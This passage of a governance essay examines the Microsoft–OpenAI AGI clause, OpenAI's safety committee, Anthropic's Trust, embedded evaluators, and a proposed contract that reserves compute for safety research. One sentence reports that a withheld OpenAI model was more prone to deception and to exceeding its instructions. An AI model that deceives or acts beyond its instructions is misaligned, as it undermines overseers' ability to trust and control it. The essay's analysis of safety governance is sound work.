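Microsoft and OpenAI had trouble defining AGI. Their 2019 contract, which became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit, defined it in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A system could outperform people at "most economically valuable work" in an office but fail on a building site, so the companies could easily disagree about whether it qualified as AGI.

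The reported $100 billion profit test in the 2023 agreement matched the most that OpenAI could owe its earliest investors, including Microsoft. This greatly weakened the clause, because Microsoft would lose access to new technology only once OpenAI could pay it in full. The Decoder notes that OpenAI did not then expect an annual profit until 2029. It also cites a source who said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. That conflicts with Piedmont Exedra's account of Nadella's trial testimony, which dates Microsoft's rights after AGI to the 2025 restructuring.

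Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of revenue once the expert panel confirmed that AGI had been reached, but it would keep its licence to models and products. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, a limit on computing power would apply, which Microsoft described as significantly larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the time.

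A lot of money depended on the panel's decision. Quartz, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. With revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would have saved $10 billion if the panel had confirmed AGI a year earlier, and Microsoft would have lost the same amount. In February 2026 the companies said they had not changed the definition of AGI or the process for confirming it. Two months later they made the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied.

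The AGI clause probably did more for OpenAI's bargaining position than for its research. Microsoft's licence applied until OpenAI reached AGI, and the clause gave safety researchers no extra time, staff or computing power. It may have encouraged OpenAI to hurry, since reaching AGI would have freed it from its largest partner. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* describes the clause both as a safeguard against commercial exploitation or abuse and as a source of leverage for OpenAI in renegotiations.

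Microsoft had leverage too. According to court documents that GeekWire examined, its 2019 investment gave it the right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure, and a Microsoft executive testified that this right covered the 2025 reorganisation. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent, while Microsoft wanted rights that would outlast AGI, and the same agreement provided both. The companies have not published their negotiations, so it isn't certain that Microsoft gave its consent in exchange for those rights.

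Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, points out that OpenAI could once have chosen not to sell AGI if that was best for humanity. OpenAI lost that option when Microsoft gained those rights. But the 2026 change also helps safety, because people can now judge how capable OpenAI's systems are without their answer moving billions of dollars from one company to the other.

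### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's strongest current protection comes from conditions set by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who agreed in October 2025 not to oppose its reorganisation if it met them. One condition concerns the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board, which can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

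A memorandum from the California Attorney General (2025) makes these powers harder to remove. OpenAI must give the committee an approval right by contract, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the memorandum. The attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change in the company's mission or control, and can hire experts at the non-profit's expense to review the proposed change.

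Not For Private Gain considered the conditions a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan but found several weaknesses. OpenAI has not published the 2024 document that apparently defines the committee's powers. Part-time directors would need their own staff to oversee a company with thousands of employees. When the group wrote, all but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board.

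The non-profit also has a financial reason to favour speed. It will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

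In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI cancelled the release even though Microsoft held a licence to its models and received a share of its revenue at the time. But Jackson describes the decision as seemingly the company's own, so it doesn't show that the committee used its power. He argues that private companies should not decide whether a potentially dangerous model goes on sale.

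The published conditions give the committee no say over the research budget. It could demand more tests before a release but could not reserve computing power for a project that might take five years. The conditions also do not cover what happens if halting a release breaks a promise to a partner.

### Anthropic's shares and its Trust

Anthropic limits its investors' votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's prospectus creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they cannot use their investments to choose who runs the lab.

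The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of Anthropic's board, holds another class of shares. Its five trustees could at first choose only one of five directors, but this number was to rise in stages to three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). According to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

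The Trust is a better defence against investors than against Anthropic's own ambitions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which would take charge only after enough founders had left. Research is therefore safe as long as the founders want to protect it. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

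Anthropic's spending commitments could put pressure on its research no matter who elects the board. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with the $131 billion it had on hand. That reserve gives Anthropic some freedom to turn down a partner's demands, but it will eventually have to sell a great deal to meet its commitments.

### Assessors inside the labs

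Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently let outsiders work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope with them and can redact confidential information or ask them to delay publication.

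Assessors could collect figures that outsiders lack, such as how much computing power a safety team requested and how much it received. METR works inside both labs, so it could compare their figures if its agreements allow this. Ciba-Geigy struggled to learn what ALZA's scientists were doing, even with its own people on ALZA's review panels. But those people represented a partner that wanted to redirect the work, and researchers may be more open with assessors who could help them get resources.

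The assessors cannot make a lab change its budget. The labs also invited them in, so a lab might not renew an agreement that had become embarrassing. It is too early to know whether the assessors will affect what the labs study.

### Weaker rights and more partners

A non-exclusive licence reduces a lab's dependence on its partner, because the lab can sell through other companies if the partner objects to a delay or a research project. A cap on the revenue share limits how much the partner can gain by pushing for more sales.

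But the cap has to be low enough to constrain the partner. In 2019 OpenAI limited how much profit its investors could take. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was very constraining. She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from cloud services, which the cap did not cover. The 2026 cap has a similar gap, because Microsoft also owns OpenAI shares, which can keep gaining value after the revenue share ends.

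These changes can also give the lab more reason to work on products. According to Quartz, OpenAI's head of revenue wrote in an internal memo that the original Microsoft terms had limited OpenAI's access to business customers. Without those limits, OpenAI can expect more sales from the same product. In the earlier effort-split example, raising the reward for product work from 2 to 2.5 would cut basic and safety work from 20 units to about 14.

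Several partners can put more pressure on a lab than one. When Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, an average of $12.5 billion a year. This came on top of an existing $38 billion contract and OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft.

A lab's partners may also all want new models on the same day. The FTC quotes one cloud company whose "core ask" was to receive models and updates as soon as the lab released them itself. A lab that promised this to three partners might need to negotiate with all three before testing a model with a small group of its own customers.

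The most direct evidence that Microsoft's money pushed OpenAI towards products concerns the next investment rather than the licence. Mira Murati, who later became OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief said OpenAI needed to reach this target to justify an investment of up to $10 billion. GeekWire reports that OpenAI then expanded its sales operation.

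This account is second-hand, and Altman may have had his own reasons for wanting the revenue. The target was for sales, so it doesn't show that Microsoft asked OpenAI to drop any research. But the account suggests that a lab with a non-exclusive licence would still face much of the pressure if it needed its partner's next payment.

### A proposal for a $10 billion investment

The terms in this section are proposals, and the lab and figures are invented. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab for 10% of its shares and a non-exclusive licence. The company pays $2.5 billion a year for four years on fixed dates, so no payment depends on a revenue target.

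The hardest problem is enforcement, because the partner has no reason to sue the lab for doing too little basic research, and the lab's managers may be happy to use the computing power for something else. The contract therefore gives an independent trustee, whom neither company can dismiss, the right to see the audits and go to court.

| Proposed term | Who could enforce it | How a company could evade it | What the partner would want in return |
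|---|---|---|---|
| The lab reserves 15% of its computing power for safety and basic research, and an outside auditor checks this every quarter | The trustee | The lab could label product work as safety research, or hire too few people to use the reserve | More shares, and access to the findings |
| The lab may delay a release for safety reasons for up to 90 days without breaching any duty to the partner | The lab, if the partner sued | The lab could blame safety when a product was simply late | The test results, and a promise that no other company would get the model first |
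| The partner has no vote on research topics, and the lab records any request it makes about them | The lab's board or the trustee | The partner could make its wishes known in private, or hint at a future investment | Regular reports, and the freedom not to invest again |
| The lab's researchers may publish safety results after a 30-day review | The researchers or the trustee | The partner could claim that too much was confidential, or managers could discourage a paper | Time to fix any flaws before publication |

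The reserve applies to all the computing power the lab uses, including any it acquires later, which avoids the vagueness of OpenAI's 20% pledge. If the auditor finds that researchers received only 9% in one quarter instead of 15%, the lab owes them the missing 6 percentage points in the next quarter, plus another 3 as a penalty, for a total of 24%. At least half of the reserve has to go to projects that no product team has requested. Otherwise, the lab could fill it with product work, such as making its chatbot more pleasant to use.

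If the lab spent $4 billion a year on computing, the reserve would cost $600 million a year, or $2.4 billion over four years. The partner owns a tenth of the lab, so its share of that cost would be about $240 million. It would probably ask for more than that in compensation, because it would expect product work to earn more than it cost. But it might accept less if the lab bought the computing power from the partner's cloud.

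The second term moves the lab's other deadlines by the length of the delay. If the lab had promised a launch on 1 November, an eight-week safety delay would move it to 27 December. After 90 days of delay, the partner could postpone its next payment but could not claim damages. The risk of a late payment gives the lab some reason to hurry, but a partner would be unlikely to accept an unlimited right to delay.

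### The evidence for these terms

The best evidence for a reserve is the Howard Hughes study of secure funding, which did not involve a commercial partner. No AI lab appears to have published an audited reserve, so its effect on research is unknown.

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in the autumn of 2026, which shows that a well-funded lab can sometimes put safety first without a special clause. Such a clause would matter more to a lab that was short of money and had promised a partner a launch date. It would need precise wording, since Auris's shareholders lost $300 million over how their contract described a regulatory approval.

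Partners might agree quite easily to give up a vote on research topics, since few drug companies had even the power to end particular projects. In 2019, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for decisions including mergers, payments to investors and changes to OpenAI's structure, according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire describes. But a term ruling out a vote on research may also achieve the least, since Microsoft's revenue expectations became OpenAI's best-known goal without one.

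Most drug companies also accept that they cannot block their partners' papers. At an AI lab, the larger obstacle to publishing may be the lab's own managers, since DeepMind tightened its publication rules without any outside partner. The proposal therefore gives the right to publish to the researchers. Letting assessors publish their own reports could also help, because a lab gains less by withholding a paper about a flaw that an assessor is free to describe.
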